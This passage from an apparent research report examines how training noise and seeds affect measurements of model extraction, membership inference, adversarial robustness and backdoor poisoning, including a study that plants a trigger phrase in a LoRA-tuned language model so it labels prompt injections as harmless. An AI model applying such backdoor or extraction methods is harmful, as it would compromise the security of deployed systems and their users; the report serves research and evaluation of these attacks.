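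For networks trained fully from random weights, removing one source of nondeterminism hardly reduces the spread in results. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that nondeterminism is worth controlling at every level or not at all. This is right for anyone who wants steadier results, but too strong for debugging. An experimenter can sample nearly the full spread by changing the seeds in deterministic mode, or by rerunning one seed with that mode off.

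Averaging predictions can reduce the spread itself. Summers and Dinneen averaged the predictions of ten models, which lowered churn from 10.7% between single models to 2.9% between ten-model groups. Another method, which needs no extra training, averages several snapshots from one training run and also averages predictions over shifted and mirrored copies of each image. It reduced their measures of variability by 61% on average. In a security experiment, however, the averaged system is a new target, so the success rates of attacks on it don't describe the single model.

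### When variance between runs is harmless

Jordan (2023) argued in *Calibrated Chaos* that variance between runs is "less of a practical issue than previously thought". The later version has a more neutral title and drops this claim from its abstract, but the evidence for the claim is strong within the range it covers.

Jordan trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points on the test set. When Jordan split the test set into halves, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their advantage on the first half came almost entirely from luck with particular images.

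Independent errors on different pictures explain nearly all of the spread in accuracy. If the errors were fully independent, the standard deviation would be 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The small excess comes from real differences between models. Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points. For 1,000 ResNet-18 models on ImageNet, the corresponding estimate was 0.034 points.

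Jordan also explains why the spread on a finite test set is inevitable. Groups of networks tend to be calibrated: of the pictures that 30% to 40% of runs label "cat", about 30% to 40% really are cats. Runs therefore have to disagree about hard pictures, and for a problem with two classes the variance of the error rate is about

error rate / (2n)

An error rate of 5% on 10,000 pictures gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. No change to the seeds would remove this variation as long as the networks remain calibrated and equally accurate.

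The argument carries over to attacks when the figure of interest is an average over many inputs, drawn at random from the population that the claim is about. Let q be the share of trained models on which the attack succeeds for a given input. With n inputs, the variance of the measured success rate between models is approximately

V + (average of q(1 − q)) / n

where V is the variance of the models' true success rates. More inputs shrink the second term but not V. Jordan's method for estimating V is to measure the total and subtract the second term, and its proof makes no assumption about what counts as an error, so it also works for attack success. Suppose the success rate on 100 random prompts has a standard deviation of 6 points between models, and the prompt-by-prompt term accounts for 4. The models' true success rates then have a standard deviation of about √(6² − 4²), or 4.5 points.

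V is probably larger for attacks than for ordinary accuracy. Jordan found that real differences between models grew when the test data differed from the training data. On ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, the same 1,000 ResNet-18 models had an estimated standard deviation of 0.257 points, more than seven times the figure for ordinary photographs. Adversarial examples, pictures with triggers and jailbreak prompts also differ from ordinary inputs, often deliberately. Jordan tested none of them, so the size of the effect for attacks still has to be measured.

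Fine-tuning can be another exception. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy across runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and tested it on 1,000 questions. The choice of questions gave an uncertainty of ±3.4 points, and variation between seeds was roughly twice as large. Independent errors on a fixed set of questions can't produce more spread than the choice of questions does, so these models must have differed in underlying accuracy.

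The argument fails for an attack on a single chosen input, because the result isn't averaged over many inputs. Of the 60,000 networks, 36% classified one of Jordan's test pictures correctly, and 61% classified another correctly. An attacker who wants a model to misclassify the first picture would succeed 64% of the time without doing anything. An experiment that poisons the training data to cause that error therefore needs many unpoisoned runs for comparison, even though the networks are almost equally accurate overall.

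## Model extraction and membership inference when training is repeated

Repeated training runs produce models that give different predictions on individual inputs, so an attacker who copies a model by training a new one can match its accuracy without matching all of its predictions (full fidelity).

### Copying a model by retraining

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) measured how closely an attacker who knows almost everything about a model's training can copy it. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The original model had one seed for its initial weights and another for the order of its batches. The attacker queried the original to label a set of pictures, then trained copies on those labels. Each copy shared both seeds with the original, one of them, or neither.

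The researchers ran each setting ten times and measured agreement on ordinary test images, adversarial examples built against the original model, and images made of random pixels.

| What the copies shared with the original | Test pictures | Adversarial examples | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and batch order | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Batch order only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
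| Initial weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

Matching both seeds left only GPU nondeterminism and raised agreement on test pictures by 0.3 points. That is too little to count as a gain, since copies that shared neither seed also did slightly better than copies that shared one. On adversarial examples and random inputs, matching both seeds raised agreement by 6.5 and 5.5 points, which is probably a real gain because the other three rows differ from each other by less than 2 points. Matching a single seed didn't help on any kind of input, which fits the earlier finding that one uncontrolled source of noise can produce nearly the full variation.

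The base accuracy on this task was 90%. Two models with that accuracy and independent errors would agree on about 81% of pictures. The observed agreement was 93%, so the models must share many of their mistakes. Agreement was highest on typical examples of a class. Training noise matters little to an attacker who only wants a working clothing classifier, but much more to one who wants to predict the original model's behavior on unusual inputs.

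The cause of the remaining disagreement is less certain than it appears from the table, because the paper describes the figures both as agreement among the ten copies and as fidelity to the original. If they measure fidelity to the original, different training labels may also have contributed, since only the copies learned from the original's predictions.

Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with the exact training set cannot exceed a fidelity of about 93.4%. That limit applies at most to this task, because in the same paper copies reached 97.6% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where the original model was 97.4% accurate. Copies disagree less with a model that is confident on more inputs. Ten repeats around one original model, with no published spread, also can't establish the limit for large or fine-tuned models, and fine-tuned networks are often less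 sensitive to small changes.

The experiment also did not include deterministic mode. If the owner had used it, an attacker with the same code, data, seeds, software and type of GPU could have regenerated the model exactly.

Researchers who test an extraction attack can measure the fidelity limit for their own task by retraining the original model a few times with the same seed. If an attack reaches 92% fidelity and the retrained models agree with the original on 93% of inputs, a better attack of the same kind could gain little, although 92% alone might look like a partial failure.

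### Recovering the weights directly

A thief can also get past this limit by working out the original's parameters from its answers. Jagielski and colleagues built such an attack for networks with one hidden layer, which compute

f(x) = Σ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ) + c

The attack has four steps:

1. Query the model at many points along a straight line through the space of inputs. The output consists of straight segments, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off.
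2. At each bend, measure how the slope of the output changes in every input direction. The other neurons contribute the same slope on both sides, so the change comes from neuron i alone and equals aᵢwᵢ, apart from its sign. This gives the direction of wᵢ.
3. Use queries elsewhere to settle the sign of each wᵢ.
4. With the hidden layer known, solve for the remaining weights by least squares.

The attack can't recover the scale of wᵢ, but this doesn't matter because doubling wᵢ and bᵢ while halving aᵢ leaves the function unchanged, as does reordering the neurons. The extracted model computes the same function as the original, so the two agree on test pictures, adversarial examples and random inputs. Training noise doesn't affect the extraction because the attacker doesn't train a model.

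The attack works only if the network has a single hidden layer with fewer neurons than inputs and the attacker can see the raw outputs as 64-bit numbers. The paper also proves that, for some networks, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the network's width. Nondeterminism therefore limits attackers who train a copy of the model, but it does not protect against an attacker who can measure the model's function precisely enough.

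### How training noise enters a membership decision

In membership inference, the attacker has to decide whether a model's loss on a record is low because the model trained on it or because the record is easy. LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, uses reference models (another name for shadow models) to separate the two. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, ran it as follows:

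1. Train many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of records. About half of the models have then seen any given record x.
2. Compute every reference model's loss on x. Fit one normal distribution, p(in), to the losses of the models that saw x, and another, p(out), to the losses of those that did not.
3. Compute the target model's loss s on x, and the ratio Λ(x) = p(in)(s) / p(out)(s).
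4. Call x a member if Λ(x) reaches a threshold. The threshold is set so that only a chosen share of non-members, such as 1%, reach it.

Training noise in the reference models widens the distributions of losses with and without the record, which makes them harder to tell apart. Noise in the target's training also changes the target's loss on the record. Suppose the reference losses are normally distributed, with a mean of 2.90 with the record and 3.00 without it, and a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases. A target loss of 2.93 gives a likelihood ratio of 2.2, and a loss of 2.97 gives 0.45. With a threshold of 1, a rerun that moves the loss from 2.93 to 2.97 changes the attack's prediction from "member" to "non-member", although the record was in the training data both times.

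*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) includes training randomness in a formal definition of membership inference. In one of the paper's games, the dataset and the record stay fixed while a challenger trains models with and without the record, using a fresh seed each time. The attacker's success is averaged over many rounds, and an attack on one released model is a single round.

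### Stable averages and unstable decisions

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models with the GPT-2 architecture, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on C4, a large collection of web text. They measured LiRA's success mainly by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, and is 0.5 for random guessing.

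Under realistic conditions, with one pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.547 for a model with 489 million parameters to 0.699 for one with 85 million. Repeating data made the attack stronger. For a model with 44 million parameters, AUC was 0.744 after two passes over half the data, compared with 0.620 after one pass over all of it.

A further experiment tested how far decisions on single records depend on the training run. The researchers trained 127 target models with 302 million parameters on exactly the same 500,000 or so texts, changing only the seed for the order of the batches. They attacked all of them with one fixed set of 128 reference models and set the threshold separately for each target, as an attacker with a single target would. For each record, they then computed the flip rate, which is the probability that the attack reaches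 different decisions on two of the targets:

flip rate = 2 · B₁ · B₀ / (B · (B − 1))

Here B is 127, B₁ is the number of targets for which the attack calls the record a member, and B₀ is the number for which it does not. The flip rate is zero if all the decisions agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. It is the equivalent of churn for the attack's decisions on one record. The researchers counted a record as a coin flip if a statistical test at the 5% level could not distinguish its decisions from fair tosses, meaning 52 to 75 "member" decisions out of 127.

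Average attack success was stable across targets, with a mean AUC of 0.752 and a standard deviation of 0.007. But at a false-positive rate of 2%, the attack's decisions on 18.4% of members were effectively coin flips. Counting every member with a flip rate of at least 0.4 raised the share to 39.8%. For non-members, the two shares were about 0.03% and 0.2%, as expected when the threshold is set to reject nearly all of them.

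Even with a threshold strict enough for a 0.1% false-positive rate, about 15% of the attack's correct "member" decisions were for coin-flip records. An auditor who attacks one model and lists the exposed people could therefore get a noticeably different list after retraining the model, even though the AUC would hardly change.

A "member" decision can still be evidence when the attack flags a record in only half of the models trained on it. If the attack also flags the record in 2% of the models trained without it, the decision is 25 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. However, the 2% false-positive rate is an average over all non-members, and the rate for a particular record may be much higher. In an example that Hayes and colleagues plot, the losses of reference models trained with and without the record overlap heavily. Measuring that record's false-positive rate directly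 would require target models trained without it, but all 127 of their target models had the same training set.

The false positive rate matters most when someone wants to prove that a company trained on their data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a judge would need to know how often the attack flags models trained without the data, and that estimating this generally requires training new models without it. One exception they give is the random canary, where the owner picks one of 1,000 similar random strings at random and publishes only that one. A model trained without that string would rank it first with probability 1 in 1,000, whatever noise its training involved. This evidence needs no retraining because the randomness comes from the owner's choice of string.

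It isn't clear how much of the instability would remain if runs differed only in implementation noise. Hayes and colleagues varied the batch order, which directly affects membership signals because it changes when each record is seen. In a related experiment, they found that records seen later in training tended to be easier to detect. A same-seed rerun keeps the order fixed, so its flip rates might be lower, unless training amplifies rounding differences enough to compensate. The study has no same-seed group to test this.

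### Noise in the attack and in the reported score

The attacker's own training also adds variation. *Exploring the limits* keeps the reference models fixed because retraining them many times would take much more compute. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) instead fixes the target and the attacker's data and rebuilds the attack with different seeds. It measures the consistency of the sets of members that the rebuilt attacks find, their coverage (the members that at least one version finds), and their stability (the members that every version finds).

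A privacy auditor who wants to know who could be exposed should look at coverage across all versions of the model, since a real attacker might build any of them. Someone who wants to make a firm claim about one record should check whether the attack gives the same result on every version. Adding versions can only increase coverage and the number of false positives, so the auditor has to recalculate the false-positive rate for the combined list.

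Average success isn't always as stable as in the 302-million-parameter experiment. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-3-0.6B, a small language model, on clinical notes with three seeds, keeping the member and non-member records, the reference model and all other settings the same:

| Attack | Seed 42 | Seed 7 | Seed 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HT-MIA, the strongest attack | 0.884 | 0.828 | 0.827 |
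| Ratio, the strongest baseline | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.809 |

With the two additional seeds, the AUC of all five attacks in the study fell by 0.057 to 0.071, and their ranking stayed the same. One model would therefore have been enough to compare these attacks, but a hospital would need more than one to measure its patients' exposure.

The paper also reports an uncertainty of about 0.002 for each AUC, calculated by resampling the evaluation records 1,000 times. Changing the seed moved the AUC by nearly 30 times that much. Resampling the records for a single model can't measure this variation. The main results use seed 42, which gave the highest AUC of the three. Any given seed had a one-in-three chance of ranking highest, so this isn't evidence that the researchers chose it for that reason.

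Jebreel and colleagues (2026) reassessed LiRA and listed four weaknesses of earlier evaluations: reproducibility across seeds, target models that overfit, thresholds set with the target's own labeled data, and test sets in which half of the records are members. They found that ordinary measures against overfitting weakened LiRA significantly, and starting from a pretrained network weakened it further. Such measures bring the losses on members and non-members closer together, so they may also leave more records near the threshold, where a small shift changes the decision.

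The share of members matters because it determines how many accusations are correct. Let π be the share of records that are members, TPR the share of members that the attack flags, and FPR the share of non-members that it flags. Then

share of "member" decisions that are correct = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

If a membership inference attack has a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 1%, 91% of the records it labels as members are members when half of all records are, but only 53% when a tenth are. Evaluating on balanced data can therefore make individual decisions look much more reliable than they would be in use, even before accounting for decisions that change when training is rerun.

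Few evaluations measure this variation. *OLMo-Detect* (October 2026), a benchmark for membership inference on language models, uses seed 42 for every run. It explains that repeated runs take a lot of compute and that the papers behind several of the randomized methods it tests don't report results from multiple seeds. Fixing the seed makes the benchmark's scores easier to reproduce, but doesn't show which gaps between methods would remain with a different seed.

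### Forgetting, and an attacker who replays training

Training noise could protect records if it hides which ones a model was trained on. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) tested this by measuring how quickly attack success falls after a model is last trained on a record. The paper defines a record as forgotten after k steps if a given attack's success has fallen to a chosen level by then.

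In one experiment, a ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet, and a batch of extra images was inserted ten times halfway through training. Ten epochs later, the precision of the membership attack (the share of its accusations that were correct) had fallen to about 65%. In a speech recognizer, planted phrases became about 330 times harder to guess within 10,000 steps of their removal from the training data. The models took longer to forget records they had seen more often.

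The researchers suspected that the forgetting occurred because the attacker did not know the noise, so they gave an attacker the full training set and the exact batch order. This attacker can replay the training twice, once with a given record and once without it, and check which replay matches the released model. If training is deterministic, one replay matches exactly, however early the record was used in training.

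The replay attack worked on Fashion-MNIST, but the paper describes the result inconsistently. According to the text, the model was a logistic regression, and the attack was 97% accurate for examples from epoch 5 even after 95 more epochs. The figure's caption describes a neural network and an attack that was always perfectly accurate, even after 45 epochs. The appendix also mentions logistic regression, which supports the text's version. The researchers expect that unavoidable GPU nondeterminism caused the 3% error rate.

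How well the result generalizes depends on the type of model. Logistic regression is a linear model, so rounding differences between the replay and the original run stay small. Training a deep network would magnify them, and without deterministic mode both replays might end up far from the released model. In deterministic mode, the same magnification helps the attacker, because adding one record can produce entirely different parameters.

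### Why unknown data order causes forgetting

Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues also prove that random data can cause forgetting in the simple problem of estimating the mean of normally distributed numbers with variance σ². For each number x, gradient descent changes its estimate θ to (1 − 2η)θ + 2ηx, where the step size η is between 0 and ½. Two runs start from the same estimate. One takes its first step on v and the other on −v, which leaves their estimates 4ηv apart. Each run then continues with its own k random numbers.

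Let r = (1 − 2η)². Every step multiplies the expected gap between the runs by 1 − 2η, so after k steps

squared gap = 16η²v² · rᵏ

Meanwhile, the random numbers give each estimate a variance of

4η²σ² · (1 + r + r² + … + rᵏ⁻¹)

The Rényi divergence measures how easily an attacker can tell two distributions apart, and is zero if they are identical. For two normal distributions with equal variance, the divergence of order α is α/2 times the squared gap divided by the variance:

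D = (2αv²/σ²) · rᵏ / (1 + r + r² + … + rᵏ⁻¹)

Since r is less than 1, each of the k terms in the denominator is larger than rᵏ, so their sum is larger than k · rᵏ. Therefore

D ≤ 2αv² / (kσ²)

The bound falls in proportion to 1/k. The influence of an unusual record, one with a large v relative to σ, takes longer to disappear. For a particular step size, forgetting can be much faster than the bound guarantees. With η = 0.1 and k = 10, the divergence is about 1/24 of the bound.

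The same calculation explains the replay attack. An attacker who knows all the random numbers sees no variance in the estimates, so any remaining gap reveals which run is which. The gap never closes in exact arithmetic, but it can on a real computer. With η = 0.1, it shrinks by 20% per step, and after about 70 steps it is too small to change a 32-bit number near 1.

However, random data doesn't always cause forgetting. The paper gives a counterexample with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a fixed number of clusters. The data has three natural clusters but the algorithm is limited to two, so it must merge a pair. A single early outlier can decide which pair, and adding 300 random points did not undo the choice. Over 200 trials, an attacker could tell with 97% accuracy whether the outlier had been present.

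### Why training noise is no privacy guarantee

In *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Hyland and Tople (2019) asked whether ordinary training is already noisy enough to count as a privacy method. They trained thousands of logistic regressions and small neural networks on four datasets. Some pairs of models had the same seed but differed in one training record, and others had the same data but different seeds. Changing the seed almost always changed the final weights more than changing the record did. In the abstract, they claim this for "any given training example", but their results include exceptions among the neural networks. They suspect these exceptions involved records used near the start of training.

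They then expressed the noise in terms of differential privacy, the standard formal guarantee. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set E of possible models,

Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean that the released model gives away little about any one record. If Δ is the largest change in the weights that one record can cause, and σ is the standard deviation of the weights across seeds, the formula for normally distributed noise gives

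ε = √(2 · ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ/σ

For logistic regression, ε was between 3.95 and 23.10 using a proven bound on Δ, and between 1.25 and 4.22 using the largest observed change. For the neural networks, it was between about 43 and 87. At ε = 43, the factor e^ε is more than a billion billion, so the inequality rules out almost nothing. Hyland and Tople acknowledge that the theorem behind the formula also requires ε to be below 1, and none of their values meets that condition. They present the larger values as a way to compare the effect of a record with that of the seed.

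The calculation also depends on the attacker not knowing the seed. Published scripts often contain it, and many people choose 0 or 42, so an attacker who can replay training could try the common ones. If the attacker knows the seed, only implementation noise remains. That noise apparently lowered the attacker's accuracy by 3 points in the replay experiment on logistic regression, and it disappears in deterministic mode.

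Hyland and Tople propose counting the noise from the seed toward a privacy target and adding only what is missing:

σ(added) = √(σ(target)² − σ(seed)²)

If the target standard deviation of the noise is 0.10 and the seed supplies 0.08, the owner adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.06. If the seed leaks, only the 0.06 remains, and ε rises by two thirds. When a method adds all of its noise from a separate secret source, leaking the seed does not raise ε.

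The distance between two sets of weights is a doubtful measure of privacy. Reordering a network's neurons can change the weights a lot, but it leaves the loss on every record the same and exposes the same people. A large change in the weights may hide a record well or not at all, depending on whether it changes anything the attacker measures.

A membership inference attack can still expose people when its decisions vary between training runs. If the attack identifies someone in half of all runs, and a company retrains and releases its model four times, the attack has a 94% chance of identifying that person at least once, assuming the runs are independent.

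## Adversarial examples and backdoors when training is repeated

Attackers look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so an adversarial example usually lies close to a decision boundary, where two labels have nearly equal scores. A tiny difference in the arithmetic can therefore determine whether the example works. If a different order of addition can move each score by at most r, it can change the label only when the gap between the two highest scores is 2r or less.

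Shanmugavelu and colleagues (2025) measured how close a point must be to the decision boundary for the order of addition to change its label. They used a linear classifier that adds up 1,000 products in 64-bit arithmetic, and moved points away from the boundary in steps of 10⁻¹². In 1,000 ordinary runs on an H100, the labels stopped varying after 700 steps. When the researchers instead simulated every order of addition, the labels stopped varying only after 2,400 steps. The distance needed for a stable label is larger in 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

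### Addition order and adversarial accuracy

The same team then tested a real network under attack. They trained 100 copies of GraphSAGE, a graph neural network, to sort scientific papers by subject. All had ten layers, the same initial weights and the same seeds, and trained for 25 epochs, so only implementation noise made them differ. For each model, they counted how many of 500 validation papers it classified correctly, first with deterministic inference and then with PyTorch's default operations. With the default operations, they repeated inference 10,000 times and counted a paper as wrong if even one repeat gave a wrong label.

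Two further tests looked for unfavorable orders of addition. In one, a gradient-based search looked for the order that increased the model's error most. In the other, a second program kept the same GPU busy with work chosen to disturb the order, and a paper counted as wrong if its label flipped in at least 75% of 1,000 repeats. The table gives the average number of correct papers for the unmodified inputs and for one strength of each attack:

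| Attack on the inputs | Deterministic | Default | Outside load | Worst order found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 405 | 403 | 402 |
| Fast gradient sign (one step along the gradient) | 340 | 340 | 328 | 321 |
| Projected gradient descent (many small steps) | 326 | 326 | 313 | 309 |
| Random noise | 402 | 402 | 389 | 383 |
| Targeted (minimizes the margin) | 316 | 316 | 303 | 298 |

Default inference did not lower accuracy on average, even under the strict counting rule. Outside load and the worst orders lowered it, though not in every case. In 8 of the 21 combinations of attack and strength, even the worst order found made no difference.

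According to the paper's abstract, standard tests may overestimate robustness by "up to 4.6%", which the text attributes to the targeted attack under outside load. In that row, the number of correctly classified papers falls from 316 to 303. That is a fall of 2.6 percentage points, or 4.1% of the original number, and rounding can't explain the difference from 4.6%. No other row shows a larger fall under load. The paper also describes random noise as minimally affected, although the number of correctly classified papers fell by 13 at the highest noise strength, the same as for the targeted attack.

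Neither of the harsher tests gives a firm limit. The search for a bad order can miss the worst one, so accuracy could fall further, but the search can also find orders that no GPU would produce. The result under load depends on requiring a flip in 75% of repeats, a threshold the researchers call arbitrary. When they raised it to 85%, the load had no effect.

These averages describe inference noise. Training noise appears in the spread across the 100 models. The standard deviation was about 9 papers, or 1.8 percentage points, in nearly every deterministic test, which is a lot for models with identical seeds. If each model had a 19% chance of misclassifying each paper, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be √(500 × 0.81 × 0.19), or 8.8. Real models misclassify some papers more often than others, which should make the spread smaller, so these models probably also differ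 in their underlying accuracy.

The difference between two such models has a standard deviation of about 13 papers (9 × √2), the same as the largest average loss under load. A laboratory that tested one model on a quiet GPU and a retrained one on a busy GPU could not separate the effect of load from the variation between training runs. To do so, it would have to test the same model in both conditions. Even then, one model may not be typical. In the targeted test, the standard deviation across models rose from 9 to 21 papers under load, so some models evidently lost far more than 13.

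Guo, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment*, trained the same networks with the same settings in TensorFlow, PyTorch, CNTK and MXNet, and found that the resulting models differed in adversarial robustness. They trained each network five times per framework and kept the run with the highest validation accuracy. If they tested robustness only on those selected models, ordinary variation between runs could explain part of the difference between frameworks.

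All these experiments attack each model directly. An attacker who reuses adversarial examples on a rerun faces a further drop in success rate, since even same-seed copies often disagreed about such examples in the extraction experiment.

### Backdoors far from their threshold and close to it

A model learns a backdoor trigger only if the number of poisoned training examples is high enough. Nearly every run learns the trigger when that number is well above the threshold, and none does when it is well below. Suppose the attack's success rate is A = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is how strongly the model has learned the trigger and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard deviation of A is then roughly 0.8 · A(1 − A), which is about 20 percentage points for an attack that succeeds 50% of the time and 0.8 percentage points for one that succeeds 99% of the time.

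How much a backdoor's success rate varies between training runs can depend on the attack. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned, using five seeds for each of four attacks. Success rates varied by less than 0.5 percentage points across seeds for BadNets (a small patch), Blend (a faint overlaid image) and BppAttack (slightly coarser colors), but ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% for WaNet, which warps the image slightly.

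In the main experiment, which trained each model once, WaNet had a success rate of 98.5%, which gives no sign that the attack is unstable. A run with only 2% of the pictures poisoned also reached 95.3%. A high success rate in one run is therefore weak evidence that an attack is far above its threshold.

The weaker WaNet backdoors also left fewer traces. On one measure of how strongly the trigger affects influential parts of the network, the two weakest runs scored 5.5 and 6.6, and the others scored between 8.9 and 9.6. Someone who trained only one of the weak models might have concluded that WaNet was hard to detect, when in fact the backdoor had partly failed.

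Other results in the paper look unstable but come from single runs. Adap-Patch, an attack designed to make the network's internal representations of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones, succeeded 30.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning and 92.2% with 0.3%. On CIFAR-100 the order was reversed, with 66.7% success at 5% poisoning and 3.0% at 0.3%. Without repeated runs, readers can't tell whether the poisoning rate or chance caused this pattern.

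Other measurements can vary between seeds even when attack success is near 100%. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested a backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, with several seeds. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with seeds 42, 456 and 678, and 99.8% with seed 67. Over the same four seeds, the score for one version of a detection tool ranged from 25.4 to 36.4.

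When training stops can matter as much as the seed. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) examines attacks on models that several organizations train together, each holding different information about the same people or objects. The success of one attack, BAEVFL, fluctuated substantially from epoch to epoch and also depended on the seed. An attack may therefore look successful only because training stopped at a favorable epoch. Testing several late checkpoints of one run would reveal such fluctuations with little extra computation, but it would not replace testing other seeds.

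### Counting poisoned examples

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, mapped a threshold in detail. Lelle used LoRA to fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to recognize prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack a language model. The backdoor made the model label an injection as harmless whenever a certain phrase preceded it. Lelle added between 0 and 50 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones and tested each model on 60 injections.

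With one seed, success was 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25, which could mean either a sudden jump or a gradual rise with large differences between runs. Lelle then trained 30 more models, with three seeds for each count from 15 to 24:

| Poisoned examples | Mean success | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 |
| 17 | 39.4% | 7.9 |
| 19 | 56.1% | 5.5 |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 |
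| 21 | 78.9% | 15.5 |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 |

The mean rises gradually, and the spread is largest in the upper middle of the range. The small test set can't account for the largest standard deviation, 21.7 points. With 60 prompts and a mean of 68.9%, independent differences between prompts would give a standard deviation of at most 6 points, so most of the spread must come from differences in the models' overall vulnerability. The position of the peak is less certain, because a standard deviation estimated from three runs has a relative error of about 50%. The dip in the mean from 21 to 22 examples is probably due to chance.

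Lelle attributes the variation to the choice of poisoned examples, since the model may learn the trigger better from some than from others. The experiment can't confirm this, because the same seed also set the initial LoRA weights and the order of the training data. Keeping the poisoned examples fixed and varying only the initial weights and data order would separate these explanations.

The threshold also depends on the setup. Twenty-five examples gave 100% success in the main experiment, but 79.4% with a different trigger phrase and 52.8% when LoRA's rank, which limits how much it can change the model, was halved to 8. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 58% with only five examples. The rank-8 results varied little between seeds even though their mean was near 50%, so a mid-range success rate allows a large spread but doesn't guarantee one.

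Seed noise also affected detection. A statistic computed from the LoRA weights separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion parameters, its AUC fell to 0.65 because changing the seed altered the weights more than poisoning did.

### A mean and spread that hide two outcomes

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) compares plain neural networks with networks that pass their output through logical rules. In one task, the model adds a handwritten digit to a given number, and the backdoor is meant to make it answer 9. With 2% of the training data poisoned, attack success on the plain network was 0.277 ± 0.352 over five seeds.

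Read as a typical value with some variation around it, this suggests a weak attack that works about a quarter of the time. The numbers fit something else much better. At lower poisoning rates, where the attack failed, the success rate was 10.1%. If four of the five runs also failed at 10.1%, the fifth must have reached

5 × 27.7 − 4 × 10.1 = 98.1%

and the standard deviation would be

√[(4 × 17.6² + 70.4²) / 5] = 35.2 points

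which matches the reported spread exactly. One run apparently learned the backdoor almost perfectly and four didn't learn it. This is an inference, because the paper lists the five seeds but not the result for each. There is little room for another reading, though. If no run fell below 10.1%, any other split with the same mean would have a smaller spread. If the researchers divided by four instead of five, as some software does, one run would still have to be near 90%.

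The 10% floor seems to come from counting inputs whose correct answer was already the target, although the paper's definition excludes them. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten add up to 9, six to 13 and one to 0. Failed attacks targeting those sums had reported success rates of 10.1%, 5.8% and 0.9%, respectively. The four failed runs had therefore probably learned no backdoor.

Other results in the paper have the same form. A result of 0.790 ± 0.390 fits four successes and one failure, and 0.599 ± 0.489 fits three successes and two failures. In these cases the mean describes none of the models, and listing the five results would be easier to explain and more informative.

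If a backdoor works in one run out of five, an experiment with three seeds misses it 51% of the time (0.8³). How much that matters depends on what the attacker controls. Corallo and colleagues assume an attacker who supplies data and can't influence training, so the victim's single run decides the outcome. Lelle assumes an attacker who trains the model and can test it before publishing it. This attacker can discard failed runs and release a successful one, so the best of several runs measures the threat more fairly than their average.

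### What seed results imply for same-seed reruns

These backdoor studies changed the seeds and didn't isolate GPU noise, so they don't directly show how much a backdoor's success would vary between reruns with the same seed.

Summers and Dinneen's experiment gives reason to expect similar variation, because changing one bit of one weight affected predictions almost as much as changing every seed. That argument is strongest for WaNet, since Tajalli and colleagues trained a ResNet from random weights for 200 epochs on the same dataset. But if the seed also determined which pictures carried the trigger, a same-seed rerun would put the trigger on the same pictures and might vary less.

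It is weaker for the digit networks, which trained for only five epochs, because fixing the seeds removed most of the variation in some very small networks. It is weakest for Lelle's models, which started from a pretrained network and trained for just 200 steps. The seed in that study also chose the poisoned examples, which would not change in a rerun with the same seed. Its spreads are best treated as a rough upper estimate of the variation from GPU noise alone.

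An experimenter could test this directly by training ten models at a poisoning rate near the threshold, with deterministic mode off and every seed and the set of poisoned examples fixed. Training a second group with new seeds but the same poisoned examples would show how much variation the seeds add.

### Order and hardware as the attacker's tools

An attacker can deliberately choose the data order and the GPU, which this report has so far treated as accidental sources of variation in measurements. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) describes attacks that change only the order in which the model sees its training examples.

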